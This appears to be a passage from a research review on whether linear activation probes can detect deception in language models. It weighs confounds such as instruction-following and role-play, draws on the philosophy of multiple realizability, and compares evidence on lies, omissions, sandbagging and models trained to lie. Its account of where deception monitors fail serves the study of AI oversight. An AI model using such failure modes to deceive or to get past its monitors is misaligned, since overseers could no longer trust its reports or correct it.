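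Context also affects a probe's output. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that text irrelevant to a sentence's truth can still shift the sentence's representation considerably along a truth direction.

### Labels under deceptive instructions

Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the label behind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe, "the prompt asked for dishonesty", agrees with another label, "the model lied". It applies when the two instructions are equally common and the deceptive one calls for a lie:

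agreement = ½[(1 − h) + d]

Here h is the share of trials on which the model lies under the honest instruction, and d is the share on which it lies under the deceptive one. In one version of the game, Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both instructions, so h = 0, d = 1 and the agreement is 1, which means the two labels match on every trial. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives an agreement of 0.785. Its labels disagreed on about a fifth of the trials, and a researcher could use those trials to test which property a probe follows.

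The original probe's training data pairs each factual sentence with both prompts, so the same share of sentences, f, is false under each. "The prompt asked for dishonesty" and "the sentence is false" therefore agree in ½[(1 − f) + f] = ½ of cases, whatever f is. This makes the label independent of falsehood, as the designers intended, but the label is still confounded with any intention to deceive that the prompt produces.

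Aliasing also makes it harder to tell whether a deceptive instruction changes how a model represents truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements as "True" or "False". One prompt asked for correct judgments, one was neutral, and one asked for incorrect judgments. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. For each prompt, they trained separate probes to predict the answer the prompt called for. The probes were highly accurate for all three prompts, and they concluded that the model keeps the factual information and changes its answer at a late stage.

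This may be right, but the probe results cannot establish it. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is "True" exactly when the statement is false. Reversing the signs of a probe's weights therefore turns a probe for the required answer into a probe for truth, with the same accuracy. High accuracy would be just as likely if the activations held only the answer the model was about to give. Applying one frozen probe under all three prompts would be more informative, because the two explanations predict opposite scores under the deceptive prompt.

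Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average features under the deceptive prompt differed sharply from those under the truthful prompt, especially around layers 10 to 16. The truthful and neutral prompts gave very similar averages. Since each average covers both true and false statements, the difference shows that the model's activations reflect the instruction, but it need not involve the model's representation of truth.

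### Role-play

A persona prompt changes what the model says, which answers are likely and what counts as following instructions. To find out which of these changes a probe responds to, von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer 1,486 factual questions, both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. For example, a model answering as the assistant says the 1969 Moon landing was real, but as a conspiracy theorist it says the government staged it.

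Most of the older probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that produced it. But the false answers all came after persona prompts and the true ones after the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which type of prompt came first. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt.

They suspected that many probes respond to whether an answer obeys its instructions, and built a separate test for this. In one example, the model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama-3.3-70B.

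| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
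| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus answers that disobey instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the fourth and fifth rows worked well with personas but still ranked obedient false answers above disobedient true ones. In most training data, an honest answer is also an obedient one, so the labels barely distinguish honesty from obedience.

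The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, whose training data breaks the link between honesty and obedience. Some training examples tell the model always to answer "No" and ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest even though it disobeys the instruction. Because the probe was trained on such examples, its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. But the training data contained no personas, so the improvement on personas is evidence that obedience had been part of the problem. The new probe was weakest on fictional personas. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693 under the shared prompt.

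Inserting answers that the model would not have written does not alone explain the failures, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers came after the assistant prompt instead. Obedience does not fully explain them either. On Gemma 4, the same probe scored at least 0.990 on the obedience test and on similar tests for an answer's likelihood and for a persona's private beliefs, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so some other confound must also contribute.

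The model's own representation of truth might also change when it takes on a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found little sign of this in ordinary role-play. They gave models the personas of historical figures such as Darwin and measured truth-probe scores for false claims that the figure would have believed. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training Llama-3.3-70B on answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When asked whether it was sure, the model defended them only 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time.

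These results suggest that the failures in role-play come mostly from the probes. The evidence is indirect, because Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message rather than in the model's reply, and they acknowledge that their probe may track how plausible a statement sounds. They also found that a probe trained on plain sentences worked in chat format only at deep layers of the Llama model. This may help explain why a truth probe trained on plain sentences scored just 0.628 at layer 18 in the persona tests. Retraining it on the token that ends each statement's turn raised the score to 0.900. The change in format may therefore cause some of the errors that make a probe seem to follow the persona.

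### Persona directions and knowledge directions

Role-play can also supply the training data. A persona direction is the average activation over several deceptive roles minus the average over several honest ones. Al Zami and colleagues tested such directions on the Liars' Bench dataset in which a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. After they added four roles that deny knowledge they have and six honest counterparts, the AUROC on this dataset improved.

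The improvement came from the wording. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies claim knowledge. Flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The direction built from the ten new roles flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

Al Zami and colleagues then kept only replies consisting of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, below the 97.5th percentile of scores from 1,000 random directions (0.733). Random directions can score this well because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, and almost any direction picks up some difference between the questions.

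They built a knowledge direction to avoid the problem of wording. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, added the same denial after each, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies (95% interval 0.728 to 0.852). It also beat the random limit on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. Although the replies were identical, a text classifier could distinguish the two sets of questions 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question rather than what the model knows.

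### What a below-chance score shows

An AUROC far below 0.5 is evidence that the activations contain information related to the label. The ally-trained probe's AUROC was 0.006, so reversing its scores would give 0.994. If the information were missing, the AUROC should be close to 0.5, but an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that it is missing, because a different probe might find it. Moderately low AUROCs may be unstable. In one of Jayabahu's settings, three runs with the same model gave 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531.

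Reversing the scores is not practical. In the game, the ally-trained probe ranks the truth correctly on ally trials and backwards on rival trials, so its user would have to know the trial type before deciding whether to reverse a score. A deception monitor is supposed to provide that information.

The choice of layer alone can also determine how well a probe detects lies. Al Zami and colleagues used the same recipe to train probes at two layers of Llama-3.3-70B. On the lies about hazardous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. The model and its lies were the same in both cases, so the low score cannot mean that the model had erased the information.

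The score also doesn't track how often a model lies. Jayabahu followed three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the ally-trained probe still had an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer when the model was lying to rivals on 90% of trials. The AUROC collapsed only when lying became almost universal, and probes at middle layers still recovered the truth then.

A low score in a published study could have any of these causes, and Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains earlier results. But aliasing might explain the AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues report for the standard deception probe on a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts. In one case, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay information. An airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers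 truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when a role calls for a lie. If so, the probe is responding to a departure from the role, and its low score is not evidence that the model no longer represents the facts.

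## Multiple realizability and the different kinds of deception

Better training data can keep a probe from detecting obedience instead of honesty, but it cannot ensure that a model has one internal state that accompanies every deception. A model might be in one state when it invents a fact and another when it hides one, and a probe trained on the first state might not respond to the second. Philosophers of mind have debated a similar possibility since the 1960s. They call it multiple realizability, meaning that different lower-level states, called realizers, can produce the same higher-level state.

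### Putnam's argument

The debate began with the theory that each type of mental state, such as pain, is identical to one type of brain state. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, traces the main objection to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam. Putnam argued that defenders of the theory would have to find a physical-chemical state that an organism is in if and only if it is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, so this state would have to be possible in all their brains. It would also have to be impossible in the brain of any creature that could exist but could not feel pain. Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists.

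The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument as follows:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize any given mental kind.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, no mental kind is identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

An obvious way out is to make a list. Pain would then be the human state or the reptile state or the octopus state, and so on. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc but, as Kim points out, gave no reason. Fodor supplied one. He wrote the bridge statement as

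S ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

where S is the higher-level property and each P is a lower-level one. He argued that such a statement can be true in every case without being a law, because the states on the right may have nothing relevant in common. For comparison, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction produces heat. But it is not a law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. The list may also be open-ended. In Fodor's example of money, every new form of payment would add an item.

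Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, doubts that a lower-level law fails to explain just because it contains the word "or". If every realizer of one property leads to some realizer of another, then the first property leads to the second, and he sees no reason to deny that this explains the higher-level law. He adds that reduction is still possible in principle if the list of realizers is open-ended only because nobody knows all of them yet. For someone monitoring a model, however, this ignorance is the main problem, because researchers cannot collect training examples of a realizer that nobody has identified.

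### Different states in the same system

Putnam compared different species. A stronger thesis is that a single system can realize the same state in different ways at different times. Fodor allowed for this when he wrote that different neurological structures might serve the same psychological function "across times or across organisms". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later writers found support for the stronger thesis in the brain's plasticity, since undamaged areas can sometimes take over a function after an injury. One of them, Terence Horgan, suggested that even one person's brain at one moment might have several ways of realizing the same mental state, but he stressed that nobody knows whether it does.

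The weaker thesis poses little threat to probes. It would mean, for example, that deception looks different in Llama and in Gemma, but researchers already train a new probe for each model. The stronger thesis would mean that the same model could be in one state when it lies to a customer and in another when it hides an ability from an evaluator, so a probe could fail even on the model it was trained on.

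### Local reductions

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 with an example about a lottery. Three claims seem inconsistent: there is only one winning number, the winning number is 03, and the winning number is 61. They are consistent if there is one winning number per week, and 03 won this week and 61 won last week. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

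Temperature seems to work like this. It is mean kinetic energy only in a gas. In a solid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the molecules can only vibrate within a lattice, and temperature is their mean maximal kinetic energy. It is something else in a plasma, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Yet temperature is a textbook case of reduction, with a separate reduction for each physical state.

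Kim made this idea more general. His local bridge laws have the form:

If a system has structure T, then it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P.

Kim thought one-way bridge laws were too weak because they make P only sufficient for M. An engineer building a system with a psychology has to control both when a mental state is present and when it is absent, and so needs a condition that is necessary and sufficient in that system. For a probe, the corresponding local bridge claim might be that when this model is selling something, its answer is deceptive if and only if the probed property is present.

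Local laws are useful only if they cover enough cases. If the same brain realized pain differently from day to day, each law might cover only one person on one day. Similarly, a bridge claim that holds for only one conversation wouldn't help monitor the next.

### Jade and emeralds

Kim also used multiple realizability to question how far evidence about one realizer extends to another. His example is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people examine millions of jade samples, find that all of them are green, and later discover that every sample was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the color of nephrite.

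Kim argues that if the evidence did extend to nephrite, observing one kind of thing would be enough to confirm a claim about any other kind. Suppose that many observations of Fs support the claim that all Fs are G. For any other kind H, each observed F is also "F or H", so the same observations would support the claim that everything that is F or H is G. This implies that all Hs are G.

Not every division causes this problem. Emeralds can be divided into African and non-African, but the greenness of African emeralds is still evidence that other emeralds are green, because all emeralds are alike in the relevant way. Kim thought pain might be more like jade. If experiments show that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, this is because of how human brains are wired, and we should not expect the same of Martians with a different kind of brain. He concluded that there may be no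 single science of pain, only separate sciences of human pain, reptile pain, and so on.

Many philosophers reject this conclusion, including McClamrock in *Emergence Unscathed*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Antony and Levine point out that a vast range of things can have a mass of one gram, yet scientists can generalise about that property without difficulty. Witmer notes that we learn about the effects of a good night's sleep from examples, even though those examples may have nothing physical in common. Block accepts part of Kim's argument. He thinks some properties of a mental state carry over from one realizer to another, but that those due to the peculiarities of one realizer do not.

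Block's distinction suggests that these replies give little support for using a probe trained on one kind of deception to detect another. All kinds of deceptive answers may tend to leave the listener with a false belief, and evidence for this from one kind could extend to others. But the direction in which a model's activations shift when it lies seems peculiar to the realizer.

If every lie in a test set followed an instruction to lie, a high AUROC is good evidence that the probe detects instructed lies. Whether it is also evidence about lies that the model tells without instructions depends on whether the two are the same kind of thing, like African and non-African emeralds, or different kinds that share a name, like jadeite and nephrite. Researchers can find out only by testing the probe on both.

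### Averages over realizers

Putnam also thought that lower-level explanations were often worse. If a square peg fits a square hole but not a round one, the explanation is the size and shape of the peg and the holes, and the positions of the atoms add only irrelevant detail. Sober replied that this is a matter of taste, since science values depth as well as generality. His example is smoking. Suppose that all cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. If P is smoking and Q is lung cancer, the probability that a smoker gets cancer is

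Pr(Q|P) = Pr(Q|A₁)·Pr(A₁|P) + Pr(Q|A₂)·Pr(A₂|P)

This is an average of the risks from the two carcinogens, weighted by how many smokers inhale each one. If A₁ is much more dangerous, the average describes neither group well, and it will change if manufacturers switch ingredients.

The AUROC of a deception probe is an average of the same kind. If a test set contains several kinds of deception and compares all of them with the same honest answers, then

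AUROC = w₁·AUROC₁ + w₂·AUROC₂ + …

where each w is the share of deceptive answers that are of that kind. For example, suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 for outright lies and 0.60 for omissions. On a test set with 90% lies and 10% omissions, its AUROC is 0.94. If a deployed model's deceptions are 20% lies and 80% omissions, the AUROC falls to 0.68, although the probe is just as good at detecting each kind as before. Reporting a separate AUROC for each kind would reveal this risk.

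### Shared mechanisms

Some philosophers think that multiple realization is less common than Putnam supposed. Bechtel and Mundale (1999) pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying macaques, which would be a poor method if the two species did not share mechanisms. They also accused their opponents of using different standards for minds and brains. Anyone who describes pain broadly enough that humans and octopuses share it, but describes brains so finely that any difference counts, will find one mental state with many realizers. Describing both equally broadly may restore the one-to-one match between mental states and brain states.

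Shapiro (2000) adds that differences between realizers count only if they affect how the thing does its job. Steel and aluminium corkscrews are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork.

Temperature summarises the motion of a gas's molecules by their mean kinetic energy, which can be the same for indefinitely many combinations of positions and speeds. A linear probe's score summarises activations in a similar way, since many different activations have the same weighted sum. So deception does not necessarily need more than one probe just because no two deceptive answers produce the same activations.

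McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, apply the idea to neural networks, which they consider the most plausible man-made realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. They accept that mental states may be multiply realizable and so not identical to brain states, but deny that psychologists can therefore ignore brains or neural networks. For example, someone who didn't know the rules of chess could learn something from the fact that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, even though people can also play chess with coconuts. They think Bechtel and Mundale, like the philosophers those two criticised, wrongly assumed that multiple realization would make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology.

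On this view, studying one kind of deception in one model can be informative even if other kinds exist. But McGrath and Russin ask whether brains and networks can realize the same states, not whether a single network has several ways to deceive.

### Universal and matched probes

A developer who relies on one deception probe makes a general bridge claim, that the state it detects accompanies every kind of deception. Training a separate probe for each kind replaces this with a set of local claims. Natarajan and colleagues compared the two approaches on one model, Gemma-2-9B, so their results bear on the stronger thesis, which concerns a single system.

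They took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including concealment, bluffing, exaggeration and partial truth. For each kind, they had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a dishonest system prompt. The dishonest prompt for partial truth, for example, tells the model to share only part of the truth and omit important details. They then used the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to train a probe on each pair. They focused on prompts because these had explained most of the variance in AUROC in their earlier tests. Another 34 pairs varied only the way of asking for honesty or dishonesty.

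On ten deception datasets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using held-out samples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Using the best matched probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the improvement varied widely.

| Dataset | Standard probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
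| Repeating such a lie when questioned | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on an evaluation | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a falsehood, as instructed | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Some of the matches make sense. The best probe for lying under pressure came from a prompt to give the convenient answer even if it is inaccurate, and probes from prompts about concealment worked well for deliberate underperformance.

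However, Natarajan and colleagues chose the matched probes after seeing the test results. For each dataset, they ran every probe and reported the best score. The highest of many scores tends to be high partly by luck, especially on a small dataset. The smallest of the ten datasets has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. If 16 probes were useless and unrelated to one another, the best would still average an AUROC of about 0.64 on a dataset that small. On the dataset about lying under pressure, which is about four times as large, the figure would be about 0.57. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise to 0.697 there, but it probably contributes to the mean of 0.797.

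To test whether the choice of probe was stable, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked the probes again on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. For lying under pressure, they chose the same probe in nine of ten random splits. So the differences between probes are partly real. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the right kind of deception, and a developer with enough of those could train a probe on them directly. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe directly on each dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, although such probes may rely on features peculiar to their dataset.

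Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether the name of a kind of deception is enough to choose a probe in advance. For each of the 16 kinds, they generated a new dataset by prompting the model either to deceive in that way or not to, using different wording from the training prompts. The probe with the matching name was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat the standard probe for 12.

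This is evidence that matching can work without seeing the test results, and Natarajan and colleagues take it to confirm that the higher scores can be reached by choosing probes in advance. But the test used new datasets, so it does not show that someone choosing probes by name would have reached 0.797 on the original ten. The deceptive responses also came from prompts that asked for them, much as the training responses did. For several kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery, many of the probes scored highly, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign that the probes partly detect something the different kinds share.

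### How many kinds are there?

The 16 names probably do not correspond to 16 internal states. Natarajan and colleagues compared the probes' scores on the same responses and found that the deception probes fell into four groups. One group contains the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, whose scores had an average correlation of about 0.85. The differences between these six kinds of deception may have little effect on what a probe detects.

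The groups only loosely match the meanings of the names. The "counterfeit" prompt tells the model to make up fake sources or evidence, and the "forgery" prompt tells it to fabricate details or evidence. These are nearly the same request, but the counterfeit probe formed a group of its own. Given how much Noël's directions depended on wording, the groups may partly reflect the wording of the prompts rather than different ways of deceiving.

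The small gain from the best single probe is also only weak evidence against a universal probe, because each candidate was trained on just one pair of prompts. A probe trained on many kinds of deception together might do better than any of them.

Matched probes also require the user to know which kind of deception to expect. Someone worried about one threat, such as a model hiding its abilities during an evaluation, may know this. A user who doesn't could run all 16 probes and flag a response if any probe flags it. This detector would be a version of Fodor's list, and each probe on it can add false alarms. If each probe flagged 1% of honest responses and their errors were unrelated, together they would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If the probes tended to flag the same honest responses, the figure would be lower, but not below 1%. The detector would still cover only the kinds of deception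 on the list.

### Training on different types of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, varied the lies in the training data instead of the prompts. They added examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or a mixture of all three to a standard training set. They then trained logistic regression probes at two depths of the open model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench. The table shows which training data gave the highest AUROC.

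| What the model lies about | 20% of the way through the model | 66% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince a user | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | Standard set only | Standard set only |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | Fabrication | Omission |
| Whether it knows hazardous information | Omission | Omission |

The match in the last row seems natural because a model that denies having knowledge is withholding it. But for the multiple-choice questions, the best type of lie changes with the layer, even though the model's answers stay the same. A user could not have predicted this from the type of lie alone.

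The mixture was never the best choice, and at the earlier layer it had the lowest average. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that combining types of lie may blur the signal. This would make sense if different types shifted the activations in different directions, since a linear probe has only one direction and can't match them all. Another possible reason is that the mixture had fewer examples of each type, because they added 1,000 examples whether or not they mixed the types. They also did no significance tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

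In the last row, even good training data did not solve the problem. Nearly all of their probes ranked the responses in reverse, most with AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents falsely denying hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to direct fabrication. If so, no single linear probe for that feature could detect both. But the reversal could also come from the difference in wording that Al Zami and colleagues found between this dataset's lies and honest replies.

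### Spontaneous and instructed deception

Researchers can produce as many instructed lies as they need, but developers usually want to detect deception that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested how well probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct transfer between these two kinds of deception. In both settings, the system prompt describes a scenario and states a relevant fact, and the user then asks about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt also tells the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt instead gives the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judges whether the response is deceptive.

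The table shows the results at layer 35, where the probes worked best. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on honest responses and the accuracy on deceptive ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

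Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse, partly because spontaneous deception is harder for any probe to detect. On instructed deception, the probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 98.0% of the balanced accuracy of a probe trained on instructed deception. In the other direction the figure was 95.6%, but that was with the most favourable way of training the probe on instructed deception, which used the last token of the prompt rather than the response.

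The gap was much larger when the probes had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed responses correctly classified 99.5% of honest spontaneous responses, but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. Random guessing would get a third of each type right, so the probe was evidently classifying many deceptive responses as honest. A probe trained on spontaneous responses classified at least 92% of each type of instructed response correctly. These are accuracies, so the poor results may partly reflect a badly placed threshold. An AUROC would show whether the probe trained on instructed responses still ranked deceptive spontaneous responses above honest ones.

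Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also works in the easier, instructed setting. Another suggestion is that the noisier labels in the spontaneous setting discouraged the probe from relying on features specific to that setting. Aliasing would also explain the asymmetry. In the instructed setting, the label records which instruction the prompt contains, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction, which doesn't help when there is no such instruction. A probe trained on spontaneous deception cannot use this shortcut, and whatever it detects instead may be present in both settings.

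The directions themselves also overlap only partly. Across the response tokens, the spontaneous and instructed directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. These correspond to angles of about 59 and 64 degrees. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, the similarities were only 0.052 and 0.008. (Steering with these directions showed the opposite asymmetry, with instructed directions generally working better.)

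So the two kinds of deception are less alike than two emeralds but more alike than jadeite and nephrite. A probe for instructed deception provides evidence about spontaneous deception in this model, but weaker evidence than its perfect score on instructed deception suggests. Transfer may be harder in practice, since Luikham's two settings had the same format and a language model wrote the scenarios for both. The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 120 responses, the judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched a human's on 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions.

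### Many directions for one kind of deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Caught in the Act* that may look like strong evidence of multiple realization. They asked models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer to a question, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They then removed directions one at a time to test how many carried this information.

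The method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear probe with weights w. It then removes the probe's direction from every activation h:

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)]w

Since w·h′ = 0, the first probe now gives every input the same score. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and continues until new probes do no better than guessing. Boxo and colleagues found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models.

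But this method can find more directions than there are ways in which a model deceives. Suppose that an activation has only two entries and that deception always adds 3 to both. Each entry also has random noise, with a variance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best linear probe gives the entries weights of 4 and 1, because the first is less noisy, and has an AUROC of about 0.99. Removing its direction leaves the one at right angles, with weights of −1 and 4. Deceptive responses still score higher along this second direction, by −3 + 12 = 9 on average, and a probe that uses it has an AUROC of about 0.79.

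This is redundant encoding, in which the same information is available from several parts of an activation. In multiple realization, different deceptive responses would involve different states. For example, lies might add 3 only to the first entry and omissions only to the second. A probe that used only the first entry would miss the omissions, while under redundant encoding it could detect both lies and omissions.

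Even in this case, a probe that added the two entries together would respond to both lies and omissions, so multiple realization does not always rule out a universal linear probe. It would rule one out if, for example, lies raised the first entry by 3, omissions lowered it by 3, and neither affected anything else, because no weighted sum of the entries could then be higher for both than for honest responses.

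A researcher could distinguish redundant encoding from multiple realization by labeling each deceptive response by type and checking whether different directions detect different types. The data of Boxo and colleagues does not allow this test because it contains only one type of deceptive response, in which the model argues for a wrong answer on request.

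## Using a truthfulness probe to detect deception

A truth probe can work as a deception detector only if it still measures truth in conversations very different from its training sentences. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether any single direction can track truth that broadly.

### The dispute over a general truth direction

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to recognise true sentences from a language model's activations. Networks trained on sentences about five subjects, such as cities and animals, could usually pick out the true sentences about a sixth. Marks and Tegmark reported that a linear probe was enough to separate true statements from false ones. These results suggested that models represent truth in the same way whatever a sentence is about.

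In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the first experiment on LLaMA 30B and added negated sentences. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on other subjects correctly classified 82.6% of sentences about scientific facts. When they negated the sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 52.6%.

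They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that is correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation" and "commonly believed". A probe for "true and contains no negation" would label every negated sentence false and so be right about half the time. An accuracy of 40.8% suggests instead that the probe partly ignored the "not" and responded to the other words.

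Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes also often fail to transfer between tasks. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and school mathematics, and trained a probe on each dataset to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Probes for the three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's answers, but most other combinations did much worse. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports similarities of at most 0.31 between directions for three sets of questions, across five models.

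Such directions can still be related, even though both papers describe them as nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in the Qwen model's 3,584-dimensional space would almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero, so 0.3 is much higher than expected by chance.

The probes of Azizian and colleagues also predict a model's mistakes rather than the truth of familiar statements. When a model gets a biology question wrong, it usually hasn't learned the correct answer, so it may have no internal sign that its own answer is false. A probe that predicts such mistakes may be detecting uncertainty. Its failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents statements it has learned are false.

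### Transfer between truth types and kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides of the dispute could be right. They propose that a model has some directions that indicate truth in every domain, others that do so in only one, and many in between, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these. If so, a probe may fail to transfer only because training found the wrong mixture.

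They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with datasets for five types of truth and two unusual kinds of lying.

| Dataset | Labelled honest | Labelled a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
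| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | An incorrect verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | The model gives its original answer, which the user also favours | The model drops its original answer for the one the user favours |
| Expectation-inverted | A false statement, after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest | A true statement, after the same instruction |

The false statements include direct negations, changed numbers and substituted facts, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting the word "not". Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply. They chose this layer because transfer between the truth types was best there, which may slightly inflate the transfer results.

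Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Transfer to other datasets varied much more.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |

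The truth-type probes also transferred to some of three existing deception benchmarks, on insider trading, sandbagging and role-play, where the prompt encourages the model to lie and the model writes its own lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that lies can be much harder to detect when a model has been trained to lie. They tested two kinds of activation probe on 31 open models. Both did better on prompted lies as models became more capable, but their accuracy dropped sharply on models trained to lie. A language model that read the liar's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers' method of verifying the models' beliefs favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning.

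### What the sycophancy labels record

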